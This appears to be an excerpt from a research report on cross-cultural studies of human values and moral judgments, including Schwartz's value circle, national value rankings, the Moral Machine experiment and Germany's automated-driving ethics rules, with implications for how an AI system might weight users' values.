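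When four scores with equal variance sum to zero, their six correlations must average −1/3, whatever people's values are. Rudnev and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the ratings rather than the mean of the four scores, so −1/3 is only approximate for their data. It is still close, since the six pooled correlations average −0.32.

Centering therefore fixes the average across pairs but not how individual pairs vary around it. Three simplified cases help interpret the results. In the first, the values are unrelated. In the second, every user's priorities follow the cosine formula exactly, and the directions φ are spread evenly around the circle. In the third, there is a single opposition, and everyone leans towards either the social or the personal side.

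| Pairs | Unrelated values | Perfect circle | Single opposition | Pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two opposite pairs | −0.33 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 and −0.56 |
| The personal pair and the social pair | −0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 and 0.08 |
| The growth pair and the self-protection pair | −0.33 | 0 | −1 | −0.41 and −0.41 |

The pooled results lie between a circle and a single opposition, with measurement error pulling all of them towards −0.33. Opposites correlate at −1 in both structures, and only the correlations between neighbouring pairs differ. Schwartz had found by 1994 that both main oppositions appear nearly everywhere, but that finding alone can't show which structure is right.

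Rudnev and colleagues overstate the conflict when they call openness and self-transcendence consistently incongruent, because the correlation of −0.41 is only slightly below the −0.33 that unrelated values would produce. The correlations of 0.09 and 0.08 are near zero but well above −0.33, which suggests that the two personal values go together, as do the two social ones.

Rudnev and colleagues defend centering as a correction for people who rate everything highly, but they also repeated the analysis without it. Almost all the correlations became positive, even those between opposing values, though their rank order was similar. Correlations between neighbouring values still differed between rich and poor countries once the analysis accounted for schooling. This check supports the conclusions about rank order and differences between countries, but it can't establish whether the correlations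 are positive or negative, because that depends on centering.

Researchers disagree about what information centering removes. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that a person's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, and they suggest that people with high averages may be more guided by values. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, ran simulations in which centering usually recovered people's values more accurately when the ratings contained a common component, but did worse when the values themselves were all positively correlated. Rudnev concluded that no general advice was possible.

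The two-level design leaves less choice, because its weights must add up to one. If a user's weight on openness rises by 0.03, the other three must fall by 0.01 each on average, which is the same −1/3 in another form. A system without information about value structure would therefore take the extra weight equally from the other values. The circle is useful only if it leads to better guesses than that. The design also loses the information that Borg and Bardi describe, since a user who cares intensely about everything and one who cares little about anything can have identical weights.

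### From a circle to an ellipse

Before 2018, several teams had noticed that the circle of values flattened into an ellipse in poorer countries. On their maps, the distance between the social and personal sides stayed large in every country, but the distance between growth and self-protection shrank in poorer ones. Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008) found correlations between growth and self-protection values ranging from −0.7 to −0.2 in student and teacher samples from 38 countries, with stronger conflict between the two in more developed countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) found the same tendency within Europe, where the strength of this conflict correlated at 0.85 with a country's level of development.

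Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, grouped 318 sets of correlations into eight clusters by similarity. Three clusters fitted the circle well. Two clearly did not fit, with openness and self-enhancement bunched on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. One of these two consisted mainly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. Region alone can't explain the misfit, because other Eastern European samples fell into a cluster that was closer to the circle.

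Researchers disagreed about how serious the flattening is. Bilsky and colleagues wrote that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse*, objected to the word "somewhat". For 98 samples from 33 countries, they calculated how much of the variation in people's answers came from each of the two oppositions. The second, growth against self-protection, accounted for 22% in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008. It was below 5% in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. A single portrait out of 21 supplies 4.8% of the variation, so in these samples the second opposition accounted for about as much variation as one question, or less. Strack and Dobewall concluded that only the conflict between social and personal values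 is universal.

The 2018 analysis covers far more countries and supports most of that conclusion. Rudnev and colleagues compared countries by the logarithm of income per head, holding schooling constant. In a country one standard deviation richer than average, the correlation between openness and self-transcendence was about 0.11 higher, and the correlation between conservation and self-transcendence was about 0.12 lower. The correlations for the other two neighbouring pairs changed less, but also in the direction that makes all four more alike. Those for opposite pairs didn't change with income after controlling for schooling. Rudnev and colleagues concluded that the contrast between social and personal focus organises values in most countries, while the contrast between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in the richer ones.

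Income alone explained up to 40% of the differences between samples, depending on the pair of values, compared with at most 13% for schooling and less than 9% for income inequality. That is a lot for one variable, but most of the variation remains unexplained. For openness and self-enhancement, one of the two pairs that vary most, income had no detectable effect until the model included schooling. A developer therefore couldn't deduce how people's values fit together from their country's income alone.

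### Why income might matter

Rudnev and colleagues borrow their explanation from Abraham Maslow, the psychologist who argued that people turn to higher needs once they have met basic ones. In a poor country, most people must focus on survival and security. In a richer country, some people can put growth first while others still put protection first, and this difference between people produces a second dimension.

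An earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) fits this account. It sorted Europeans into five types by their value priorities. Four types, with about 80% of the people, fell along a line from a social to a personal focus. The fifth, which rated both openness and self-transcendence highly, was more common in richer countries and absent from some of the less developed ones.

Among countries with similar incomes, those with more years of schooling were closer to a single opposition. Rudnev and colleagues hadn't expected this and suggest two explanations. The result may be a statistical by-product of income and schooling rising together, or schools may teach children to sort conduct into selfish and considerate, which would strengthen the social–personal opposition and weaken the other. If the second explanation is right, schooling probably doesn't produce the round circle, although it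 could still help produce the main opposition.

Questionnaires may be failing to detect a second dimension that does exist in poorer countries. Some respondents give much the same answer to every portrait. Strack and Dobewall found more of this in less developed countries, and samples with more of it tended to show less variation between growth and self-protection (the correlation was −0.71). But uniform answering should weaken both oppositions, and it was almost unrelated to the strength of the social–personal opposition.

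The answers in Turkey's 2008 sample were the most uniform of any, and its results on both oppositions were the weakest, so its missing second dimension may well be an artefact. Slovakia's sample from the same round had the strongest social–personal opposition of all but almost no growth–protection opposition, a pattern that careless answers would not easily explain.

Rudnev and colleagues also consider whether the portraits merely mean different things in different countries. They think it highly implausible that three instruments would all produce the same pattern of bias. This is reasonable, but the instruments are not fully independent. The World Values Survey adapted its ten portraits from the European questionnaire, and all three instruments ask people to describe their own values.

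### What a single shared rule gets wrong

Suppose the only information a system has about a new user is that they are one standard deviation above average in openness. The best simple prediction for another value, in standard deviations from the average, is the correlation between the two. For self-enhancement, that prediction is 0.60 above average in the sample with the highest correlation and 0.36 below average in the sample with the lowest. A rule based on the pooled correlation would predict 0.09 above average in both samples, which is 0.51 too low in the first and 0.45 too high in the second.

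For an individual, larger errors would often mask these. Even with the right correlation of 0.60, people's scores would scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.80. That scatter averages out over many users, but the error from the shared rule has the same direction for every open-minded user in a country, so the system would consistently underrate ambition in one country and overrate it in another.

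The two samples are extremes among 376 estimates, so their results are partly due to chance. The teacher samples averaged about 270 people, and chance alone can shift a correlation by about 0.06 in samples of that size. Differences between questionnaires add to the spread. Still, the correlations for all six pairs varied across samples more than chance could explain.

In the cosine formula, a user whose weight on openness is 0.36 can have a φ of 45° or 135°. At 45° the user also cares about other people, and at 135° about personal success. If directions were spread evenly around the circle, the two angles would be equally likely. Where openness and self-enhancement correlate strongly, as in Slovakia, 135° is more likely.

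In the earlier example of the job abroad, "go" narrowly beat "stay" for a user at 45°. If the system wrongly places this user at 135°, "go" scores 0.65 and "stay" scores 0.37, so the system confidently recommends leaving the parents behind when the two options should be nearly tied.

Guesses about the opposite side of the circle are safer. The same user should be below average on conservation in every sample, by between 0.45 and 0.86 standard deviations. This suggests keeping the two main oppositions at the shared level and moving the relation between them to the local level, along with the priorities. The system would then ask every new user at least one question about each opposition, instead of inferring the second answer from the first. The extra question takes little effort, and the user's own answer is better evidence than a national correlation.

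The flattening may also affect the shared estimates of how far an answer serves each value. Researchers had found that self-transcendence predicts favourable attitudes to immigrants more strongly in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues suggest this is because people in poorer countries who rate self-transcendence highly also tend to rate openness low. If openness makes people more welcoming to immigrants, the two effects partly cancel. Their explanation is untested, but if it is right, a system that learned in Sweden what a caring user thinks about immigration would often be wrong about caring users in Ukraine.

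### Whether one person's values form a circle

All of these correlations describe populations, but φ describes one user, so the cosine formula also needs the circle to hold within individuals.

An ellipse could arise if everyone's priorities follow the wave but, in poorer countries, most people's directions cluster near 135° (personal) or 315° (social), with few in between. The cosine formula would then still work for each user, and only the system's starting guess would have to vary by country. An ellipse could also arise if many people in those countries have priorities that no single direction describes. A system would then have to store each of their weights separately. The five types that Magun and colleagues found suggest clustering.

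Gollan and Witte (2014) tested how well the circular model fits individuals. According to Rudnev and colleagues' summary, it described the priorities of more than 70% of European respondents quite well, but it fitted less well in Southern and Eastern Europe. So clustering is probably not the whole explanation. The formula is also least reliable for individuals in some of the places where the circle flattens. Part of the misfit could again come from people who answer every question alike, since identical ratings give no direction on the circle.

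Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion using unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map. A computer moves the points until each person is close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. The method doesn't require the values to form a circle, but if they do, nobody can be close to two opposite values. The values formed a circle in all five samples, and the maps represented most individuals well.

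Borg and Bardi later repeated the analysis on the same samples without centering. They needed a third dimension, which mostly reflected how high a person's ratings were overall. The values still lay in a nearly flat circle, so centering does not produce the circle within persons.

These samples provide little evidence about poorer countries. Of the 2,883 people in them, 2,808 lived in Britain or the United States and 75 were university students in Iran.

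Both studies used general questionnaires, whereas an assistant meets its users in particular situations. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, argue that the theory is really about such moments, because it holds that pursuing one value on a given occasion gets in the way of pursuing its opposite. They asked adults with an average age of 24 to report, over a week of everyday life, how important various values were in what they were doing. They did this three times, several weeks apart, with 449 people at first and 218 by the end. The pattern within persons was stable over time and resembled the circle to some degree.

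The safest course for a system that serves one person is to check the fit as it goes. After a handful of answers, it can compare the user's weights with the closest wave. If they match, φ is a good summary, and the system can use it to fill in the remaining weights. If they don't, the system should stop using the circle for that user and ask about each value separately. This will probably happen more often in some countries than in others.

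## How much priorities differ between countries and between people

The two-level design leaves value priorities to the local level, but these are partly shared across countries too. In most countries, people on average rank the welfare of those close to them near the top and power at the bottom. Priorities differ more among people in the same country than between countries.

### A ranking that most countries share

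In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) averaged people's ratings of the ten basic values on the older survey of abstract values. They relied mainly on representative or nearly representative samples of adults from 13 nations, though some samples covered a single city, such as Osaka or Moscow. To see whether the results held more widely, they added about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. They shifted each sample's ratings to a common mean of about 4, so that nations whose people rate everything highly would not distort the comparison.

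| Basic value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
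| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages for the other nations. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The lowest among the adult samples was 0.80, in Chile.

Groups whose averages correlate this highly can still have real differences. The teachers' and students' averages correlate at 0.93, yet the two groups differ significantly on eight of the ten values, with students caring more about stimulation and hedonism and teachers more about tradition and security. Because there are only ten points, the wide gap between benevolence and power also raises the correlation considerably, even if nations disagree about the values in between.

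The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, which on average rated conformity above every other value and self-direction unusually low. Students in six African nations had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide averages but 0.94 with the averages for their own region, so they seem to share a ranking that differs from the worldwide one. Poor data probably explain some of the difference, since several of the ten values were not clearly distinguished in six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda.

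The ranking could also depend on which questionnaire items represent each value. To test this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items into two halves, 20 times. Importance scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average, after a correction for the shorter lists. A few odd items are therefore unlikely to have produced the ranking, though both halves came from the same questionnaire.

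### Why benevolence ranks above power

Schwartz and Bardi attribute the agreement to what groups need from their members. The most important need is cooperation within families and other close groups, because constant conflict would endanger the group's survival. Members must also be willing to work, solve problems and find new ideas. And they must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing. Parents, teachers and leaders encourage the values that serve these needs and discourage those that interfere with them.

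Benevolence supports cooperation directly, and people learn it early, at home. Universalism extends cooperation to strangers, which is important in schools and workplaces, but it can weaken loyalty when groups are in conflict. Self-direction encourages invention and is satisfying in itself, usually without harming others. Security and conformity help keep the peace, but they discourage new ideas and frustrate personal desires, so they rank in the middle. Power satisfies the people who have it, but often by harming others.

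The African exception can fit the same reasoning. Schwartz and Bardi note that households in those nations averaged more than ten people, with little privacy. Coordinating so many people requires obedience to common rules, and independent behaviour is more disruptive. They present all of this as tentative, which is right because they devised the explanation after seeing the results. If power had ranked in the middle, they could have explained that just as well by the need for leaders.

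A two-level system can start from a shared ranking when it has no information about a user. Excluding hedonism, the adults' ratings average 4.57 for self-transcendence, 3.75 for openness, 3.10 for self-enhancement and 3.81 for conservation. Openness and conservation nearly balance, so the average direction φ is about 2° from self-transcendence.

But these four averages hide large gaps between the narrower values within each group. Within conservation, security averages 4.38 and tradition 2.85. Within openness, self-direction averages 4.42 and stimulation 3.08. The circle implies that someone who rates self-direction above the average will tend to do the same for stimulation, but not that the two will be equally important. A system that uses the ten narrower values would have to store their average ranking separately from the circle.

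### Singapore and the United States against the average

A country's ratings are easy to misread without the worldwide averages. The 149 teachers surveyed in Singapore ranked security first, benevolence second and tradition seventh. Compared with teachers elsewhere, they rated benevolence about average, but tradition 0.56 points above the norm, the largest difference for any value, and self-direction 0.48 points below it. American students ranked benevolence first, but they differed from the norm mainly in rating achievement and hedonism higher and universalism lower.

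Such comparisons help to describe a culture but would be a poor way to set weights, because a weight should reflect what matters most to people, not how they differ from others. The American students rated power 0.28 points above the worldwide student average and self-direction 0.21 points below it. A system that used these differences as weights would favour power over self-direction, even though the students rated self-direction at 4.37 and power at 2.67. The same problem arises if a system places users on the circle by whether they are above or below average on each value, as Huismans and van Schuur did with their students.

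### How far knowing the country helps

National averages can differ even though the people in each nation overlap almost completely. To measure the overlap, researchers split the variance of people's ratings into two parts. If B is the variance of the country averages and W is the variance among people within a country, the share between countries is

ρ = B / (B + W).

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much values differ between countries and between people, using three datasets with different questionnaires. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries worldwide. On average, a little over 10% of the variance was between countries. The share was larger for conformity, tradition and security than for benevolence,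 universalism, self-direction and stimulation. For the single item "devout", it was about 25%. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that culture does not determine people's values, and that only conformity seems to be shared by members of a culture.

The correlation between a person's score and their country's average is √ρ. If a system predicts each person's score using their country's average instead of the worldwide average, the standard deviation of its errors is √(1 − ρ) times as large.

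| Share of variance between countries | Correlation between country average and personal score | Reduction in the error of a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 29% |

With a share of 10%, knowing a person's country makes a guess about their priorities only 5% more accurate. The American students' average for universalism was 1.7 standard deviations below the norm, but that figure uses the spread of national averages, which at that share is only 0.32 times the spread among individuals. Measured against the spread among individuals, the gap is about 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 29% of the American students would care more about universalism than the average student worldwide.

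Surveys could understate the differences between countries if people rate themselves against their neighbours. Someone in a very traditional country might report being only moderately traditional because everyone nearby is more so. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for national differences in how people use the rating scale, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

Many researchers still use national scores. Ralston, Egri and colleagues defend the practice in *A 21st Century Assessment of Values across the Global Workforce*, using data from managers and professionals in 50 societies. Agreement within societies was moderate, averaging 0.61 on an index where 1 means identical ratings. But this index compares the spread of ratings with the widest spread possible, so people in one society can score as agreeing simply because people everywhere rate the value similarly.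 Agreement was highest for benevolence, at 0.68, although countries differ relatively little on it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a national average distinguishes one country's people from another's.

Differences between countries matter more on some subjects than others. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the share of variation that lies between countries for 243 questions, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. It averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion and 9% for science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. Even on the subjects where countries differed most, people within a country differed more than countries did. Saucier and colleagues (2014) also found the largest national differences in religion, everyday norms, family roles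 and ethnonationalism, rather than in the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study.

Most of these questions are about attitudes to specific issues, not basic values. Two users can care equally about benevolence but disagree about whether a divorce would be kind to the children. In the formula, that disagreement belongs in s(v, a), the estimate of how far an answer serves a value, rather than in the weights. A developer who adjusts only the weights for each country may miss the larger differences.

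### When equal priorities give different averages

Country averages are also hard to compare because the questionnaires generally lack scalar invariance. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier studies of the 21-portrait questionnaire, in which researchers could separate only seven values and found scalar invariance for none. An early version of the 57-portrait questionnaire did better, with 10 of its 19 values passing the exact test across eight countries.

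Cieciuch and colleagues suspected that the exact test was too strict, because it requires the starting points of the ratings to be identical in every country. They reanalysed the same data with an approximate test, which allows small differences as long as they average out to zero, and all 19 values passed. This is encouraging for comparisons among similar countries, but the participants were mostly young volunteers, and six of the eight countries were European. The test of 49 cultural groups, which used the exact method, did not find scalar invariance for any of the higher-order values.

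A small measurement error can be enough to change a system's advice. Suppose people in countries A and B have identical priorities, and people in A rate each of the four higher-order values 4.4 on average on the six-point scale. In B, the translation of one of the three conservation statements uses a warmer word for "obedience", which raises everyone's rating of that statement by 0.9. B's average for conservation becomes 4.7, while its other three averages stay at 4.4. Centering each person's ratings doesn't remove the error, because it subtracts the same amount from all of them.

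Suppose a system sets each weight at 0.25 plus 0.2 times the centered score. In A, every weight is 0.25. In B, conservation gets 0.295 and the others get 0.235 each. For the job abroad in the earlier example, the default advice in A is "go", by 0.525 to 0.500, but the one badly translated statement changes the default advice in B to "stay", by 0.524 to 0.506.

This error raises everyone's score in B by the same amount, so it would not change the order of people within B or the correlations between values. It could change the order of the values, but only where the gaps between them are small. An error of 0.3 could easily reorder universalism, security and conformity, but it could not lift power above benevolence, because the two are more than two points apart in the worldwide ranking.

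### Counting people instead of averaging them

*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) argues that a national average describes an imaginary middle person and hides opposing priorities within the country. It proposes counting how many people have each pattern of priorities.

Witte and colleagues start with ten ideal profiles, one for each basic value. In the stimulation profile, stimulation ranks first, its neighbours hedonism and self-direction share the next place, and the ranks continue round the circle to security, tradition and conformity at the bottom. They correlate each person's ratings with all ten profiles and assign the person to the closest one if the correlation is at least 0.50, leaving everyone else unclassified. They applied this method to 92,415 people in 30 countries from two rounds of the European Social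 Survey. Four countries in the 2014 round show how widely the results vary (figures are percentages of respondents).

| Closest profile | Sweden | Poland | Lithuania | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 31.4 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Benevolence | 20.9 | 26.5 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Self-direction | 18.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Conformity | 2.7 | 19.9 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Tradition | 1.6 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
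| The other five | 6.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 11.3 |
| Unclassified | 18.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 48.2 |

Sweden and Lithuania look much further apart here than a variance share of 10% would suggest. Counting people by profile can exaggerate modest differences, because a small change in someone's ratings may move them from one profile to another. But even in Sweden the most common profile covers less than a third of people, so weights based on it would suit only a minority.

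The group sizes are unstable in some countries. In Portugal, the universalism group grew from 7.8% to 17.0% between the 2012 and 2014 rounds, while the unclassified group shrank from 46.4% to 36.6%. A population is unlikely to change its priorities that much in two years, so differences in sampling or interviewing are a more likely cause. Group sizes changed much less in most other countries with two rounds of data.

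### Change since 1981

Local weights can also go out of date. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports on a study in which Jackson and Medvedev compared answers to 40 questions in the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread between national averages grew on 27 of the questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the proportion of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

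Values can change differently in countries that grow richer at similar rates. Wealth per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. A work ethic in children also became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Nearby countries have become more alike, even as values have diverged across the world as a whole. The divergence slowed in the later rounds of the survey.

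These questions mostly concern attitudes, so they don't show that the ten basic values have diverged as much. Most of the variation is also within countries. In the latest round of the same survey, Palikot and colleagues found that country accounted for less than 10% of the variance, on average, in the qualities people want in children. Still, a developer who relied on each country's first survey would now overestimate how much Australians value obedience and underestimate how much Pakistanis do.

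### Weights by country or by person

Asking users a few questions about themselves should reveal much more about their values than knowing their country. In the study of 49 cultural groups, the three statements about each of the 19 values had an average reliability of 0.70. Answers to all three would reduce the error in estimating how much someone cares about a value by 45%, to √(1 − 0.70), or 0.55, times its original size. A single statement would have a reliability of about 0.44 and would reduce the error by 25%. Knowing the person's country reduces it by about 7%, after allowing for noise in the ratings. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine results from different questionnaires.

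Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers barely predicted which values they would put first in a concrete situation. National averages have the same weakness because they come from the same kind of questionnaire. A system might do better to learn from the choices a user makes in conversation.

Other group labels are poor substitutes for information about the individual. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used surveys from 81 countries to sort people into groups by their values alone. Values varied about a tenth as much within these groups as within groups based on gender, income or ethnicity.

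Knowing a user's country is most useful before the user has revealed anything. A system could start with the proportions that Witte and colleagues counted in that country and revise them as it learns about the user, instead of giving everyone there the same weights. The odds that a new user fits the universalism profile rather than the conformity profile would start at about 12 to 1 in Sweden and about 1 to 2.6 in Poland. If the user then gives an answer that 80% of the universalism group would give but only 20% of the conformity group, the odds are multiplied by four in both countries. Universalism becomes the better guess in Poland too, at about 1.6 to 1, and a second, independent answer of the same kind raises the Polish odds to about 6 to 1.

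Some users won't want a system to keep a profile of their values, and a country default may then be the only local information it has. That default would improve on the worldwide ranking most in places such as Uganda, where students' average priorities correlated with that ranking at only 0.57. In most other countries, it would improve little on the worldwide ranking for benevolence or self-direction. Country is more informative about religion and sexuality, but people within a country still differ so much that asking the user would be better than relying on the national average.

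## Moral judgments across societies: the Moral Machine and a study of 60 societies

The value circle describes personal goals, and people can share a pattern of goals without agreeing about right and wrong. Moral judgments might still follow a similar pattern, with people nearly everywhere leaning in the same direction but to different degrees. Researchers have looked for this in millions of choices from an online game about self-driving cars and in anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world.

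### Choosing who survives a crash

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, shows players a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes children, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve focus on a contrast in species, number, age, sex, fitness or social status. The program also varies at random which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

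Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.6 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each contrast, they calculated how much more often players spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the dilemmas. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. One group always dies, so if players spare the young with probability *p*, they spare the old with probability 1 − *p*, and

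p − (1 − p) = 0.49.

This gives *p* = 0.745, so players spared the young about three times out of four.

Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women tended to spare female characters, though women did so more.

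This agreement is more like the shared ranking of values than the value circle, because an average preference for sparing the young doesn't show whether the players who hold it also tend to favour people who obey the law. A two-level design could therefore take a shared default from these results, but they don't establish a shared structure.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players. They measured how many standard deviations each country's nine preferences were from the average country's, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence.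 The same clusters appeared among players who relied only on the pictures, so differences in translation probably didn't create them.

The preferences for sparing young people and for sparing high-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than players elsewhere for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

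As with national averages for values, measuring differences between countries in standard deviations can make small differences look large. Suppose the average gap for age is 0.49 and the standard deviation between countries is 0.08. A country one standard deviation below average has a gap of 0.41, and its players spare the young 70% of the time instead of 75%. The country would stand out on a chart of the clusters, but its players would still make the same choice in most cases.

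The differences correlate with other features of the countries. Players from collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, favoured the young less. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and players from countries with greater economic inequality were more likely to save the rich over the poor. These correlations suggest that the national differences are real, but they also make some of the differences a bad basis for programming cars. If living with inequality leads people to value the poor less, a car that copied their choices would extend that inequality to who survives a crash.

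### The same order of dilemmas in 42 countries

The website also offered three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person on the side track. In Footbridge, the man must push a large person in front of the boxcar to stop it.

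Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, found that participants in every country accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The average acceptance rates across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%. Rates varied considerably between countries, especially in Asia. Participants in China and Japan accepted sacrifice much less than Americans did. However, the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so comparing only these three exaggerates the difference between East and West.

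Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 across the 23 countries with data on this. Earlier research, all of it in Western societies, found that people trust someone less if that person endorses such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that losing a friend's trust is worse where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing the view or even holding it. If they only avoid expressing it, part of the variation reflects caution about what to say in public rather than moral disagreement.

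A more recent paper, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), reports that a similar study in 45 countries found broadly consistent results. It accepts that the order is universal but argues that Awad and colleagues gave no evidence for attributing it to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. The objection is fair, since a norm shared by every society would produce the same order. For a two-level design, the cause matters less than the order itself, although an order that depends on norms could change when the norms do.

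### Country weights for a car, and the German rule

A manufacturer could turn these results into a set of weights for each country. The car would load the weights for the country it was in and use them to score each possible manoeuvre. Suppose that it must hit either one child or two pensioners, and that only age and the number of lives count. With invented weights of 0.6 for number and 0.4 for age, sparing the pensioners scores 0.6 and sparing the child scores 0.4, so the car would spare the pensioners. In a neighbouring country with the weights reversed, the same car would spare the child.

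The Moral Machine helps less with such weights than its size suggests. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session each focus on one contrast, so players weigh age directly against number mainly in the one random dilemma. The gap of 0.49 doesn't measure how many pensioners' lives a player would give up for one child's. It also combines how many players favour the young with how consistently they do so.

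Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know public opinion, because people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they find the rules unacceptable. They don't recommend simply following it. Whether country weights could ever be right, and not just popular, depends partly on moral theory. *The Relativistic Car* (2021) explains that relativists, unlike universalists, can accept that the same action is right in one culture and wrong in another with different beliefs.

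Germany had already ruled out some of these weights. In June 2017 the government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for such vehicles. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission's chair, quoted by the law firm Hunton, named human dignity among the requirements the guidelines take into account. Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and a car that gave a pensioner's life less weight because of age would treat that person as worth less than others. The government adopted a plan to implement the rules two months after their publication, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

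The rule conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills children to save adults. The German rules match players' preference for saving humans over animals, but leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

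The rule also differs from the fixed limits in the formula for a two-level design, which reject certain answers. It forbids using age to choose between hitting the pensioners and hitting the child, but doesn't forbid either outcome in itself. To follow it, a developer would have to set the weight on age to zero or prevent the car from estimating age at all.

### Who played, and what they could choose

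The players chose to take part, and all of them had internet access. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic details after the trolley dilemmas, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. If young, educated internet users in different countries are more alike than the rest of those countries' populations are, the website's data will understate the differences between countries.

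Awad and colleagues reply that their clusters match cultural groupings known from other surveys, and that the players probably resemble the first buyers of self-driving cars. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) provides some evidence from people outside this group, reporting high acceptance of sacrifice in trolley problems among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

Another objection is that the game does not let players say that a feature should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, which suggests that self-selection did not create the main preferences, at least in these two countries. Others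 could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women, whereas 87.7% of those forced to choose would save women. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people when they had that option.

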